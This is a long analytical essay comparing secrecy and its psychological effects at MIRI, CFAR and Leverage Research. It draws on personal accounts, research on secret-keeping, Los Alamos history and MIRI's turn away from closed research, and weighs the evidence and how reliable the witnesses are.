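| MIRI in 2017, as Taylor recalls | What each researcher is working on | Leadership, at a meeting | No, and colleagues shouldn't ask | No procedure described; she complained |
| MIRI in 2017, as Soares recalls | Results and directions, if the project leader wishes; participants under discussion | Project leaders, at least for results and directions | Researchers were still arguing about it | Go to Soares |
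| US clearances in 2017 | Information that an authorized official has classified | Officials with classification authority | Often, but the existence of some projects is itself secret | Formal challenge, then an interagency panel |
| Conjecture in 2022 | Information that could speed up AGI | Project leader and coordinator | Yes, but preferably without volunteering it | Project leader, coordinator or quarterly review; no independent appeal |

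The table is somewhat unfair to MIRI, because it compares Conjecture's and the government's written rules with two people's memories. Conjecture's staff may have found the policy harsher in practice than it looks on paper, and MIRI may have been more relaxed than Taylor remembers. Conjecture's policy also leaves a great deal to one executive, Leahy, who decides whether a leak was deliberate and therefore grounds for immediate dismissal, unless he is under suspicion himself. One reader complained that the policy mostly describes a process and hardly explains how to tell whether an idea is dangerous, which seems to be left to project leaders and the coordinator. Still, a new employee could read what Leahy was entitled to decide and raise objections at quarterly reviews.

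Conjecture also acknowledged that keeping secrets takes an emotional toll, particularly on young people who socialize mostly with colleagues. It said the difficulty "should be embraced" and that by default it should avoid employing people who find secrets hard to keep. But it also listed circumstances that make secrecy more stressful, such as frightening or long-running projects and having trusted friends outside the secret. It suggested not putting anyone only on secret projects, and adding a trusted person to a project for emotional support, who would know roughly what it was about but not the technical details. The company did not promise to do either. Two staff members had volunteered as confidants for people who would rather not take a worry to Leahy or the other senior managers.

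## Whether people at CFAR and Leverage reported the same things

Leverage Research kept secrets too, but it studied psychology, and accounts of it don't suggest that its members kept quiet for fear of speeding up AI. If they suffered in similar ways to Taylor, then either secrecy harms people whatever the reason for it, or Leverage and MIRI had something else in common that harmed them.

### Curzi's account of Leverage

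In her October 2021 post, Zoe Curzi described a group with a plan to save the world, where members overworked and superiors debugged the people under them. She had symptoms that lasted after she left. She also described an unofficial agreement that people signed when they left, promising not to talk badly about Leverage.

The 2014 visitor who commented on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* could confirm much of this from personal experience and thought the rest fitted what they had seen. As the visitor understood the plan, members would study how to change their own psychology, turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and take over the world. The visitor never came across a nondisclosure agreement or heard talk of "demons", but didn't stay long enough to form a firm impression of how Leverage affected people.

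The talk of demons at Leverage came later, out of its psychology research. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Ozy Brennan, 2025) traces how this happened, using interviews with ten people who had been associated with groups in or near the rationalist community. Leverage had a theory of the mind called Connection Theory, which was meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Members drew diagrams of one another's minds. They also practised "belief reporting", in which a person firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported in this way that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

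When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers tried other approaches, including bodywork. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. "Demon" began as a metaphor for such a process, but many researchers gradually began to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

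Taylor believed during her psychosis that she might harm people nearby just by moving. Some people at Leverage feared something similar from their colleagues, and their fear did not come from thinking about AI. This weakens the idea that such beliefs required MIRI's subject matter. It fits better with something common to both places, the many hours people spent looking for hidden faults in their own minds and other people's.

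### How Leverage responded

Geoff Anders, Leverage's executive director, replied in a letter. He expressed sympathy and offered to reimburse employees of any organization in the old collaboration for what they had spent on therapy. He said Leverage would publish more about its "intention research", which concerned how people affect one another without speaking. He also named four people, including Anna Salamon of CFAR, whom former members could approach if they did not trust Leverage. To prevent further conflict, he said, Leverage would publicly separate itself from the rationalist community.

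According to one reader's summary of Leverage's later essay on intention research, the research began with bodywork and turned into members interpreting one another's body language in detail. The essay reportedly admitted that relations between members then became so bad that Leverage dissolved the original project to defuse the tension. Lydia Laurenson reports in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that Anders suddenly restructured most departments in 2019 and that almost all the employees left.

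Leverage also held an inquiry, which attributed much of the harm to how the collaboration was organized. The same reader, who had checked many earlier claims about Leverage with people who knew it, found it plausible that three to five people out of about 45 (roughly 7 to 11 per cent) had extremely negative experiences. But some of the people with the worst experiences had refused to talk to the investigators. The reader took this as a sign of broken trust and thought the inquiry had given it too little weight. The true number could be higher, because the people an organization has hurt most are likely to be the least willing to talk to its investigators.

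Other former members remember Leverage fondly. One, writing under a pseudonym, called its intellectual environment the best of their life and said people there had respected their wishes and boundaries. They said the worst part was hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. But they also knew of at least two colleagues who had had seriously bad experiences, and attributed the difference to Leverage's size and loose organization.

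Brennan's interviewees also described very different experiences. Some research groups stayed basically normal to the end, while others fell into cycles of abuse with no single culprit. In those groups, a trainer might break somebody down in a six-hour debugging session, then lie awake with panic attacks from being debugged herself. Leverage also disliked firing people, and instead moved researchers who were doing badly or hurting others from group to group.

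Curzi's exit agreement dates from Leverage's breakup in 2019. Its first clause asked people to be generally positive about each other. A reader asked Anders whether he would explicitly release everyone from it, since a promise to be positive makes it easier to publish good memories than bad ones. The agreement came too late to have caused what happened while Curzi was a member. It could have made recovery harder if people felt they couldn't talk about their experiences, and it could have hidden those experiences from anyone thinking of joining a similar group. Leverage already had some restrictions before the agreement, including a written checklist from 2017 on managing information.

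### The dispute about CFAR

CFAR also used debugging, but its staff disagree about how it was used. PhoenixFriend, a pseudonymous commenter on Taylor's first post who claimed to have worked at CFAR, supported her comparison with Leverage and described leaders debugging junior staff who found it hard to refuse. Other staff denied that CFAR was like this. One wrote that a pattern described in the discussion matched their experience "zero percent".

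A flat denial from one employee is strong evidence at an organization with fewer than ten staff, because a colleague in the same small office would probably notice a system of compulsory debugging. But the staff changed quickly. Four of the six people working full-time in October 2015 left during the next three years, and five others joined and left in the same period, according to the former employee's list in the thread on Curzi's post. Two honest people could therefore have had rather different experiences of working at CFAR. A senior employee might also remember debugging as a conversation between friends while a junior one remembers it as part of the job.

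To weigh these possibilities for PhoenixFriend, one would need to know when that person worked there and in what position. But people who write such accounts have ordinary reasons to hide their names. The 2014 visitor to Leverage had posted anonymously for years to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. After commenting again in 2021, the visitor received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who they were.

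Brennan's account of CFAR is closer to the denials. Brennan accepts that CFAR used to blur the lines between developing its curriculum, managing people and giving therapy, but finds nothing on the scale of Leverage. CFAR mostly tried its new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. It didn't hold eight-hour debugging sessions. This is good evidence about how CFAR developed its techniques, but PhoenixFriend's complaint was about how CFAR treated its staff, which could have been bad even if CFAR was careful with volunteers and workshop participants.

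Ten days after Curzi's post, Salamon and Anders discussed Leverage in public (*Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct. 23 conversation*). In the thread on Curzi's post, Salamon also faced an accusation that CFAR's leaders had tolerated serious harm by men in the community. She denied intending to tolerate it, but said she had made "stupid and harmful errors" and should have recognized one man's behaviour sooner. CFAR had already published a statement about that man, admitting serious failures but maintaining that it acted as soon as it learned of the abuse. After later allegations about someone else, CFAR brought in Julia Wise, an outsider it thought was better at spotting such problems. Salamon added that she knew of nobody putting in the time needed to protect a community of many hundreds.

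These admissions suggest that CFAR's leaders could miss serious harm close to them, so the fact that they didn't notice a problem is weak evidence that there wasn't one. But the admissions don't confirm PhoenixFriend's account, because they concern abuse by individuals and not how CFAR debugged its staff.

In such a small community, an outsider to one organization could be part of the leadership of another, and there were few people whom everybody would have regarded as neutral. Salamon, who acted as a go-between for Leverage, was independent of it, and some of its former members may have found her easy to talk to. But Taylor had not trusted her enough to accept her help with keeping secrets at MIRI.

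### How similar were the three organizations?

A commenter on Taylor's post thought that an ordinary observer would be at least ten times more horrified by the worst part of Leverage than by the worst of MIRI or CFAR. Others who knew several of these organizations also thought Leverage was worse. The 2014 visitor scored places they had visited by how much they could distort people's sense of reality. They gave Leverage about 9 and said that none of the others, which included MIRI, CFAR and several startups, would score above 7. Another person who had been close to these organizations wrote that some had a few related problems but that Leverage was much more extreme.

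Taylor argued that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, which could be true even if it happened there in a milder form. She wasn't trying to decide which organization was worse, so the table compares features, not how badly each one hurt people.

| Feature | MIRI | CFAR | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about research | Yes, towards outsiders. **Contested** between colleagues: Taylor and Soares remember the rule differently | No comparable rule described | Yes, even between its own research groups, according to Brennan |
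| Silence about the organization | **Contested**: Taylor reports pressure to protect the "brand", but no agreement on leaving | **Contested**: Taylor reports the same pressure | Yes: a written agreement in 2019 |
| Debugging across ranks | Little direct testimony; Taylor's main debugging partner was a housemate | **Contested**: PhoenixFriend describes it, other staff deny it | Yes, though much more intense in some groups than others |
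| Claims of unique importance | **Contested**: Taylor felt uniquely responsible, and Soares rejects that outlook | **Contested**: Taylor describes MIRI and CFAR as one circle here | Yes: a plan to save the world |
| Time pressure | Yes, from AI timelines; **contested** how urgent they seemed | Shared worry about AI; no separate account of its effect on staff | Very long hours, but no deadline set by AI in these accounts |
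| Living and working together | Common among friends, not a general arrangement | Much the same social circle as MIRI | Yes, in shared houses |

Of the three organizations, Leverage has the most features that nobody seriously disputes. It also has the strangest beliefs and probably the most people harmed for its size. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and once interned at Leverage, wrote that multiple people there clearly had what he would call psychotic breaks. So the complaints seem to be worse where more of these features are present, but we can't tell which of the six features matters by comparing only three organizations.

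### Secrecy inside Leverage

Comparing groups inside Leverage is more informative, because they had the same founder and norm of secrecy. According to Brennan, research groups normally hid their work from each other, but the results varied enormously. Groups with a practical goal, such as the one starting the cryptocurrency Reserve, tended to function better. Even people inside Leverage thought the groups that held ten-hour debugging sessions were more like a cult.

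So secrecy between groups was not enough to cause serious harm, and people's daily work seems to have mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because people who were already struggling may have preferred the psychology groups, and Leverage moved people between groups. Still, someone building a cryptocurrency finds out fairly soon whether it works, while a group hunting for demons in its members' minds has no such check on its beliefs.

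Brennan partly blames secrecy for what went wrong. Because the groups hid their work, the healthier ones couldn't see what was happening in the others or tell them it was abnormal. Groups that were already in trouble couldn't see what the others were doing either. They became paranoid about sabotage, sometimes by demons, and then cut themselves off further.

This supports Taylor's complaint about secrecy between colleagues, if she remembers the 2017 rule correctly. It does little to support the claim that MIRI's refusal to publish was harmful in itself.

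Brennan's essay mentions publishing among the activities of healthier groups, alongside learning to program and building a giant dome. MIRI gave up much of this contact with the outside world when it closed its research. However, its staff were working on mathematics and software, where a proof can be wrong or a program can fail to run. This gave them a check on their technical ideas that the debugging groups at Leverage lacked, but not on whether their fears about the future were reasonable.

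### Isolation and the belief that everything depended on you

Secrecy was one of several things that isolated people at Leverage. Members lived together to save money and mostly socialized and dated within the group, which had no policy on who could date whom. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled members' mail, and looked after people who had a crisis when debugging stirred up past trauma. Much of this was probably kind, but Brennan reports that some members found themselves helpless after they left. One person quoted by Laurenson remembered that many people "dropped off the face of the Earth" when they started working there.

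Leverage's bad reputation isolated its members further. At rationalist parties they had to defend or apologize for their employer while other guests made small talk, so they went to fewer parties. Someone who can't describe their job because it is secret may stay home for much the same reason. If isolation caused the harm, then secrecy at MIRI, shared houses at Leverage and outsiders' contempt could all have contributed without any of them being essential.

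Leverage also isn't a clean case of urgency without AI. Brennan says researchers there, like Ziz's group, felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived, so that small details of their lives seemed to decide the fate of humanity. Brennan also thinks many rationalists keep having tense conversations about psychology because they believe that AI may kill everyone and that their own mental problems are stopping them from helping. Some of Leverage's members may well have thought this way. But Leverage lacked the narrower fear that Taylor describes at MIRI, that discussing an idea might make the catastrophe come sooner.

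An interviewee who knew Ziz's group said that believing every action has great meaning is "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person". This closely resembles the scrupulosity Taylor reports. But the same belief helped Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found work and became less depressed, though he thinks nobody could live like that forever.

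Blume is one person, and an interviewee who is doing well is likely to remember such a period more warmly. But his case shows that enormous stakes don't always make a vulnerable person ill. He had a small, concrete task he could finish, while Taylor worried that her thoughts might destroy the world. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people also do better when they feel secure enough to push back or leave. A researcher with savings and friends elsewhere might therefore work in the same office without being harmed.

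### Witnesses who had read one another

As Taylor acknowledged, she read Curzi's post before writing her own and organized much of hers around Curzi's points, looking for a parallel to each at MIRI or CFAR. Someone who searches her memory of one organization for matches to a list of another's problems will find more resemblance than someone who describes it from scratch. The post would also naturally include little about how MIRI differed from Leverage.

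One reader thought that some of Taylor's parallels changed what Curzi had said. The reader understood Curzi to be complaining that Leverage had treated someone's psychotic break as an achievement, whereas Taylor compared this with the fact that psychotic breaks had also happened around MIRI. The reader also noted that Curzi had quoted one person at Leverage comparing Anders favourably with Kant, and that Taylor had summarized this as Leverage's view of him. Another commenter warned against reading too much into colleagues' failure to recognize psychosis, because people often miss even blatant cases. The commenter had once noticed an acquaintance's episode when a friend who had seen most of the same signs did not.

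The later accounts aren't fully independent either. Taylor was one of the people Brennan talked to, and Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners. Laurenson says in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that she grew close to Leverage's members, found their methods helpful, and had experiences they would have called "intention objects". Habryka thought almost everything in her article was literally true, but that it emphasized the wrong things and disparaged Curzi's account. Writers this close to their subjects can get people to speak frankly, but they may also adopt their friends' explanations.

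People also chose whether to come forward. Those who had suffered had a reason to write, as did those who wanted to defend their friends, but former employees with little to report mostly had neither reason. Silence about the organization worsens this selection bias at Leverage and, if Taylor is right, around MIRI too. That silence may have isolated people who were struggling, and it also prevents anyone from counting them.

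## What studies of secrecy show about workers and groups

Psychologists and sociologists have studied people who keep secrets for governments, companies, friends and families, and who had no stake in the dispute over MIRI. This research can show whether the effects Taylor describes are common among people who keep secrets and how large they usually are, but it can't establish what happened to her.

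### Hiding a secret and dwelling on it

Early experiments tested the idea that secrecy could be harmful because hiding something in conversation takes effort. In one, women with eating disorders had to conceal the disorder from the person they were talking to. In others, researchers gave volunteers an invented secret, such as the word "mountain", and told them to keep it to themselves. Hiding things was tiring, perhaps because people have to watch what they say for slips.

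In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Slepian, Chun and Mason argued that these experiments had missed most of what it is like to have a secret. They define secrecy as an intention to conceal information from someone, so a person can have a secret while alone. Someone who is unfaithful on a business trip has a secret days before seeing their spouse. In ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets, people caught their minds wandering to their secrets far more often than they had to hide them. Those whose minds wandered more often also had lower wellbeing, however often they had to hide their secrets. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) report that when both habits were included in the same analysis, only thinking about the secret outside conversation predicted lower wellbeing.

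Part of this link may exist because unhappy people brood more. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* describes two studies of daily life, one following 240 people for 14 days and the other 207 people for a week. When a secret came to mind unbidden, participants felt worse at that moment and, in the second study, about two hours later. They did not feel worse when they thought about it on purpose. The delay makes it harder to attribute the result to a bad mood bringing the secret to mind, although a bad afternoon could still cause both the unbidden thought and the later low mood.

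Some earlier findings have failed to replicate. A 2012 paper by Slepian and others reported that recalling a big secret made hills look steeper and changed how people threw a beanbag at a target, as if they were carrying a weight. Pecher, van Mierlo and colleagues (2015), in *The burden of secrecy*, could not reproduce either effect, and a meta-analysis that included eight sets of exact replications found no effect on how steep hills looked. Slepian, Masicampo and Galinsky answered that some volunteers fail to recall a secret that really preoccupies them, which hides the effect on those who do. That may be right, but it changes the claim from big secrets to preoccupying ones. The later research on wellbeing doesn't rely on these measures, because researchers ask people directly how they feel. But Slepian is an author of much of it, and more work from unconnected laboratories would help.

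These findings make it more plausible that frightening ideas Taylor couldn't discuss kept hurting her outside the office. If brooding causes most of the harm, a secret can hurt a researcher even when nobody asks about it, and leaving MIRI would not have ended the problem. The findings also suggest that the relief Soares reported from closed rooms was limited. Closed rooms spare people the effort of watching what they say, but that effort seems to be less harmful than brooding.

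The studies mostly concern personal secrets, though, such as an affair, and people may brood on those because they are ashamed. Taylor might have brooded on AI systems that torture people even if nobody had discouraged her from talking about them. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky partly addressed this problem by comparing secrets with personal facts that people had never mentioned. Thinking about the secrets made people feel more isolated, which in turn made them feel more tired. But people usually have a reason for keeping one fact secret and merely not mentioning another, so the secrets were probably more troubling to begin with.

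### Keeping an employer's secrets

Secrets that an employer imposes are closer to MIRI's. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, report five main studies and two supplementary ones, with 12,211 participants in all. They expected imposed secrets to make people feel isolated, and therefore stressed, but also to give them a sense of status, and therefore of meaning.

One study separated secrecy towards outsiders from secrecy between colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned full-time employees in Britain and the United States to recall a secret they kept for their employer from outsiders only, one they also kept from some of their coworkers, or one about a coworker, told to them by that coworker. Of these, 460 had a suitable secret and passed the checks. Their average isolation ratings were 2.34 for secrets kept from outsiders only, 2.78 for those also kept from colleagues,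 and 1.96 for a coworker's secret. The gap between the first two is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two kinds of employer secret did not differ significantly in stress, status or meaning.

This supports the view that a rule against asking colleagues about their work isolates people more than a ban on publishing does. But the comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. The employees also chose which secrets to recall, and secrets kept from coworkers may more often concern layoffs or mistreatment, which would be unpleasant to know about anyway.

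Another study analysed the answers of 8,419 American federal employees to a 2016 survey. Of these, 35 per cent had access to national security secrets or said their agency had asked them to sign a nondisclosure agreement in the past two years. On five-point scales, these employees scored 0.06 points higher for stress and 0.13 points higher for meaning than the rest. Controlling for rank, age, workplace and relations with management reduced the gap in meaning to 0.08 and barely changed the gap in stress. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their jobs.

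In the analysis with all these controls, each additional point of satisfaction with the manager above one's own supervisor was associated with 0.17 less stress, over three times the size of the increase associated with secrecy. Engaging more with other people at work was associated with less stress only among employees with secrets. This finding was also exploratory, but it suggests that a rule discouraging conversation between secret-keepers could remove something that helps them cope.

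Federal employees may be unusually well suited to secrecy, since the government screens people before giving them clearances and those who hate the work can leave. The survey also measured ordinary stress, and a few people could suffer badly without changing the average much. Still, if requiring secrecy were enough to make many people miserable, a survey of thousands of employees would probably have found a larger difference.

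In this study, 592 employees described 3,046 secrets, including 563 that they no longer had to keep. Current secrets were slightly more isolating than old ones, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but a week later people rated the two about equally stressful. The researchers suggest that sensitive information may remain stressful after it becomes public. If so, a secret's content can matter more than the obligation to hide it, which would shift some of the blame in Taylor's case from MIRI's secrecy to the ideas themselves.

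The benefits appear fairly consistently. When 771 employees read a job advertisement, those whose version required secrecy expected the job to be more isolating (by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale), but also to bring more status and meaning, and no more stress. In another study, of 607 people, participants felt a greater sense of status and meaning from keeping an employer's secrets than from keeping secrets for family, friends or coworkers. Some of MIRI's researchers may therefore have liked closed work for reasons besides the freedom to think. Slepian and colleagues treat status and meaning as benefits, and for most employees they probably are. But Taylor complained partly that she felt too important, as though the alignment problem were uniquely her job, and someone who feels that way might be better off with less of both.

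### Whether people overrate secret information

Taylor also believed that secret knowledge gave MIRI's leaders an authority that nobody could check. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments that tested whether people think better of information because it is secret.

A press article, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), gives figures for the first two. In the first, 97 Americans advised the State Department on whether to support four foreign politicians. They had one good and one bad piece of information about each. Some thought the bad information was classified and the good public, and others thought the reverse. On a scale from one to five, support averaged 2.53 when the bad information was classified and 3.01 when the good information was.

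In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets. The papers argued different sides, according to the researchers, whom Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had been classified rated its quality 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89. In the third experiment, people judged others' decisions more favourably when the decisions were based on secret information.

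A commenter on the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013) questioned whether it is a mistake to trust secret reports more than public ones. It is an error only if the secret reports are no better, and the commenter saw no evidence that a classified report is less accurate than a newspaper. The blog's summary of the paper also concedes that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. This is a fair defence of readers who think a classified document is more likely to be accurate, since a government may have protected it because it came from a good source, but it does little to defend those who think the same document is better argued, because they can see the arguments for themselves.

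The samples were small and all three experiments come from one team, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it makes Taylor's claim about authority somewhat more likely. The third experiment supports her claim most, because people in it gave someone else credit for having used secret information. Colleagues outside a closed project at MIRI had even less information than the students, who could at least read the papers. But Taylor herself reacted partly in the opposite way, and thought it ridiculous when Soares, as she understood him, hinted that somebody could assemble an AGI from existing pieces. The experiments better explain why a group might defer to its leaders than why a sceptic in the group would be frightened.

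### How secrecy holds a group together

In 1906 the German sociologist Georg Simmel published an essay on secrecy and secret societies. He argued that a secret separates people who know it from people who don't. Those who know it depend on one another's discretion, which gives them a reason to trust each other and a bond they share with no one else. Outsiders may become suspicious of them. Members also come to value what they know more because others don't know it. Simmel wrote that "what is withheld from the many appears to have a special value", which Slepian, Anicich and Halevy quote to support their prediction about status.

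If everyone at MIRI had known the same secrets, the division Simmel described would have separated the whole institute from outsiders, as it separated the people in Soares's closed rooms from everyone else. If each project kept its work from the others, the division was between people who shared an office, which fits Taylor's distrust of her colleagues. Simmel offered a theory with historical examples, not measurements, so his agreement with either Soares or Taylor proves little. A united group can also lose touch with critics, which is roughly what people feared about Leverage.

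In *Bringing Secrecy into the Open* (2014), Jana Costas and Christopher Grey distinguish formal from informal secrecy. Formal secrecy depends on official rules. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, staff signed the Official Secrets Act, and people in one hut often didn't know what the next hut did. Informal secrecy depends on trust and custom, as when a manager tells a friend at work which colleague is about to lose their job and both understand that the friend must not repeat it. Costas and Grey think that both kinds shape how people see themselves and how others control them.

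Much of the secrecy Taylor complains about was informal. MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy was formal, but nobody had written down that she shouldn't publish her blog post about timelines or that discussing the "brand" was unwelcome. She and Soares disagree about whether the rule on colleagues' projects was formal. She remembers an instruction from above, while he remembers an offer of help. Informal secrecy is easier to ignore because there is no written rule an employee can be dismissed for breaking, but it is also harder to know whether one has complied. An employee at Bletchley Park could ask what the Official Secrets Act covered, whereas Taylor had to work out from people's reactions what she was free to say.

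### Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, was extremely secretive towards outsiders but allowed a good deal of openness inside. The scientists lived on an isolated mesa, censors read their mail, and they could not tell their relatives what they were doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted strict secrecy between colleagues as well. He wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. He believed this protected the project from spies and made it more efficient, because people would "stick to their knitting" instead of indulging their scientific curiosity.

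J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought that scientists would solve problems faster if they understood how their work fitted into the whole. He held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about progress and difficulties throughout the laboratory. Machinists, technicians and most of the scientists' families did not have this access. Groves tolerated the colloquium, which he thought did more for morale and a sense of common purpose than for exchanging information.

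Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that the Army had sent clever recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office for Feynman to explain the purpose in a lecture. The recruits became excited, worked nights and invented better methods. By Feynman's account, their output rose ninefold, from three problems in nine months to nine in three. But they had also begun to run several problems through the machines at once, and Feynman was a storyteller recalling events from thirty years before.

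Feynman also describes visiting Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, where compartmentalization had become dangerous. Workers there stored uranium in solution without knowing that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction. Feynman had to tell the staff facts that Groves's rule had kept from them before they could make the plant safe.

*Critical Assembly* (1993), a technical history of Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson and her co-authors, describes how the laboratory changed course in 1944. Its scientists found that plutonium from reactors wouldn't work in the gun-type bomb they had planned, and Oppenheimer quickly reorganized much of the laboratory around a different design. Staff who already knew about each other's problems could presumably make that change more easily, though the urgency of the war and ample money helped too.

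Openness also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, was passing information to the Soviet Union, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Groves blamed the colloquium for making Fuchs's treachery so disastrous. Tighter limits on sharing information would probably have left Fuchs with less to pass on, but they wouldn't have stopped all spying. David Greenglass, a machinist outside the colloquium, gave the Soviets sketches of parts he had seen in the workshop.

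At least one of the scientists found the secrecy itself hard to bear, though nobody surveyed their mental health. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned within weeks of arriving in 1943, after Groves reproved him and Oppenheimer over a technical question Oppenheimer had discussed with the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Condon told Oppenheimer that the extreme concern with security was "morbidly depressing". Joseph Rotblat, another physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He could discuss the physics at the laboratory's open colloquium, but he later wrote that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving and to let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland.

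Los Alamos makes it more likely that MIRI could have kept its results from the public without telling researchers not to ask about each other's work. It also makes Soares's account of closed rooms more believable, since Oppenheimer's scientists talked freely inside a fenced site. It does not show that MIRI's more cautious researchers were foolish, because a stricter rule guards against colleagues like Fuchs. But Los Alamos employed thousands of people and had foreign spies among them, while MIRI had a few dozen staff and mainly feared that an idea might leak by accident.

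None of this research measures how secrecy affects a small group who believe their own secrets could end the world. The secrets in the workplace studies were usually about clients, finances or future plans, and the researchers recorded stress and isolation, not psychosis. Their results can't simply be extrapolated to higher stakes, which might increase the dread, the sense of purpose or both.

The bomb's designers once faced such a possibility. At a small meeting Oppenheimer called in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who was also there, went over the calculations and soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. The physicists kept the question from the public, but everyone at the meeting could work on it, and they could use physics to answer it. Taylor had no comparable calculation for whether a blog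 post would hasten AGI, and by her account she had few colleagues she could have asked to check one.

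## Whether closed research was worth its cost at MIRI

When Soares announced the nondisclosure policy in 2018, he expected it to speed up MIRI's research significantly. Two years later, MIRI's leaders turned away from the closed research they had been most excited about.

### The 2020 announcement

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project to find new, practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent had "largely failed". He still had some hope for the theory behind it, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main work. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, saying the research had made "less concrete progress than we expected".

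Soares was unsure whether the project failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He did not blame secrecy, and an open project could have failed for any of these reasons. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other people had published. Soares also thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, so he might have persisted with the same results if he had expected to have fifty years.

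MIRI ran no similar project openly, so we can't tell whether secrecy made things worse. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was mathematical. Scott Garrabrant had developed a way of describing an agent without fixing where it ends and its surroundings begin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. This work doesn't show that MIRI's open research did better than its closed research, because a new mathematical framework counts as a result even if nobody can build anything with it, while the closed project was supposed to lead to something practical.

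Secrecy could still have contributed by delaying criticism, which would count as carrying out the project badly. The 2020 update makes this more plausible. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside. MIRI said this shortened feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from the 2017 research. If closer contact with colleagues helped people notice that a project was failing, contact with outside critics might have helped them notice sooner. But outsiders would first have had to learn an unfamiliar theory, and few had shown much interest in MIRI's earlier ones.

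### The donor's problem

A reviewer who assessed AI safety charities each year for donors found MIRI's secrecy policy very awkward to deal with. The reviewer accepted that some research might have to be secret and didn't want charities to publish dangerous results just to attract donations. But MIRI would look the same from outside if it had produced nothing worth publishing, if its researchers were enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets, or if they were hiding misconduct. The reviewer thought the staff seemed intelligent, but pointed out that talented groups working in isolation have often spent years on pointless work.

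A donor can learn something from a group's silence only if silence is more likely under one of these explanations than another. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in four chance that a closed group has valuable results. If the group would publish nothing either way, the donor should still think the chance is one in four after five years of silence. The donor has to look for other evidence, such as the group's earlier work or its own reports on its progress.

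MIRI said in 2019 that progress was slower than it had hoped. The reviewer gave this little weight, because they thought such statements mostly reflect how much an organization likes to sell itself. A commenter replied that an organization trying to mislead donors would be unlikely to volunteer that it was disappointed. The commenter seems to have been right, because MIRI stopped treating the research as its main focus a year later.

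This commenter also doubted that secrecy had deprived MIRI of much scrutiny, because most academics and companies ignored its results even when it published them. The few outsiders who engaged with the results mostly said they didn't see why the approach would work. The commenter supported MIRI because they trusted its leaders' reasoning. But another participant recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had donated a substantial amount because it liked the paper on logical induction. The commenter confirmed this and remembered that the foundation had thought poorly of MIRI's research before that paper. If they were both right, publishing one good result had changed a major funder's mind. For reasons like this, the commenter wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

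To show that closed research was producing something, the commenter said Soares had solved the first version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly the question of how an AI could justify trusting a successor as capable as itself. Soares had said so but hadn't published the solution. The commenter believed him, and may well have been right to, but a donor who didn't already trust Soares couldn't check the claim.

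A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested judging an organization by its public output, whether or not it also does secret work. Donors would then treat secret research somewhat like a charity's overhead, as spending that produces nothing they can see. This protects them from paying for imaginary results, and it is probably the best they can do without inside knowledge. But it is a harsh test for MIRI, which spent about $6 million in 2019, mostly on research it kept closed. If the secret work was valuable, donors who followed this advice would have given too little.

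Someone trustworthy could also read the secret research. In the 2018 edition, the reviewer suggested that major donors could do this and vouch for the research to smaller ones, and said that if MIRI already had such an arrangement, it was keeping it secret. Elsewhere, a commenter proposed that researchers could have an outsider evaluate an idea privately, demonstrate what the idea let them do, or do equally impressive work in public. Another commenter thought that people with a strong public record should be able to get something like tenure for secret research, provided that nobody had to take their instructions on trust. That condition is relevant to Taylor's complaint, which was mainly about having to defer to MIRI's leaders, not about donors funding their research.

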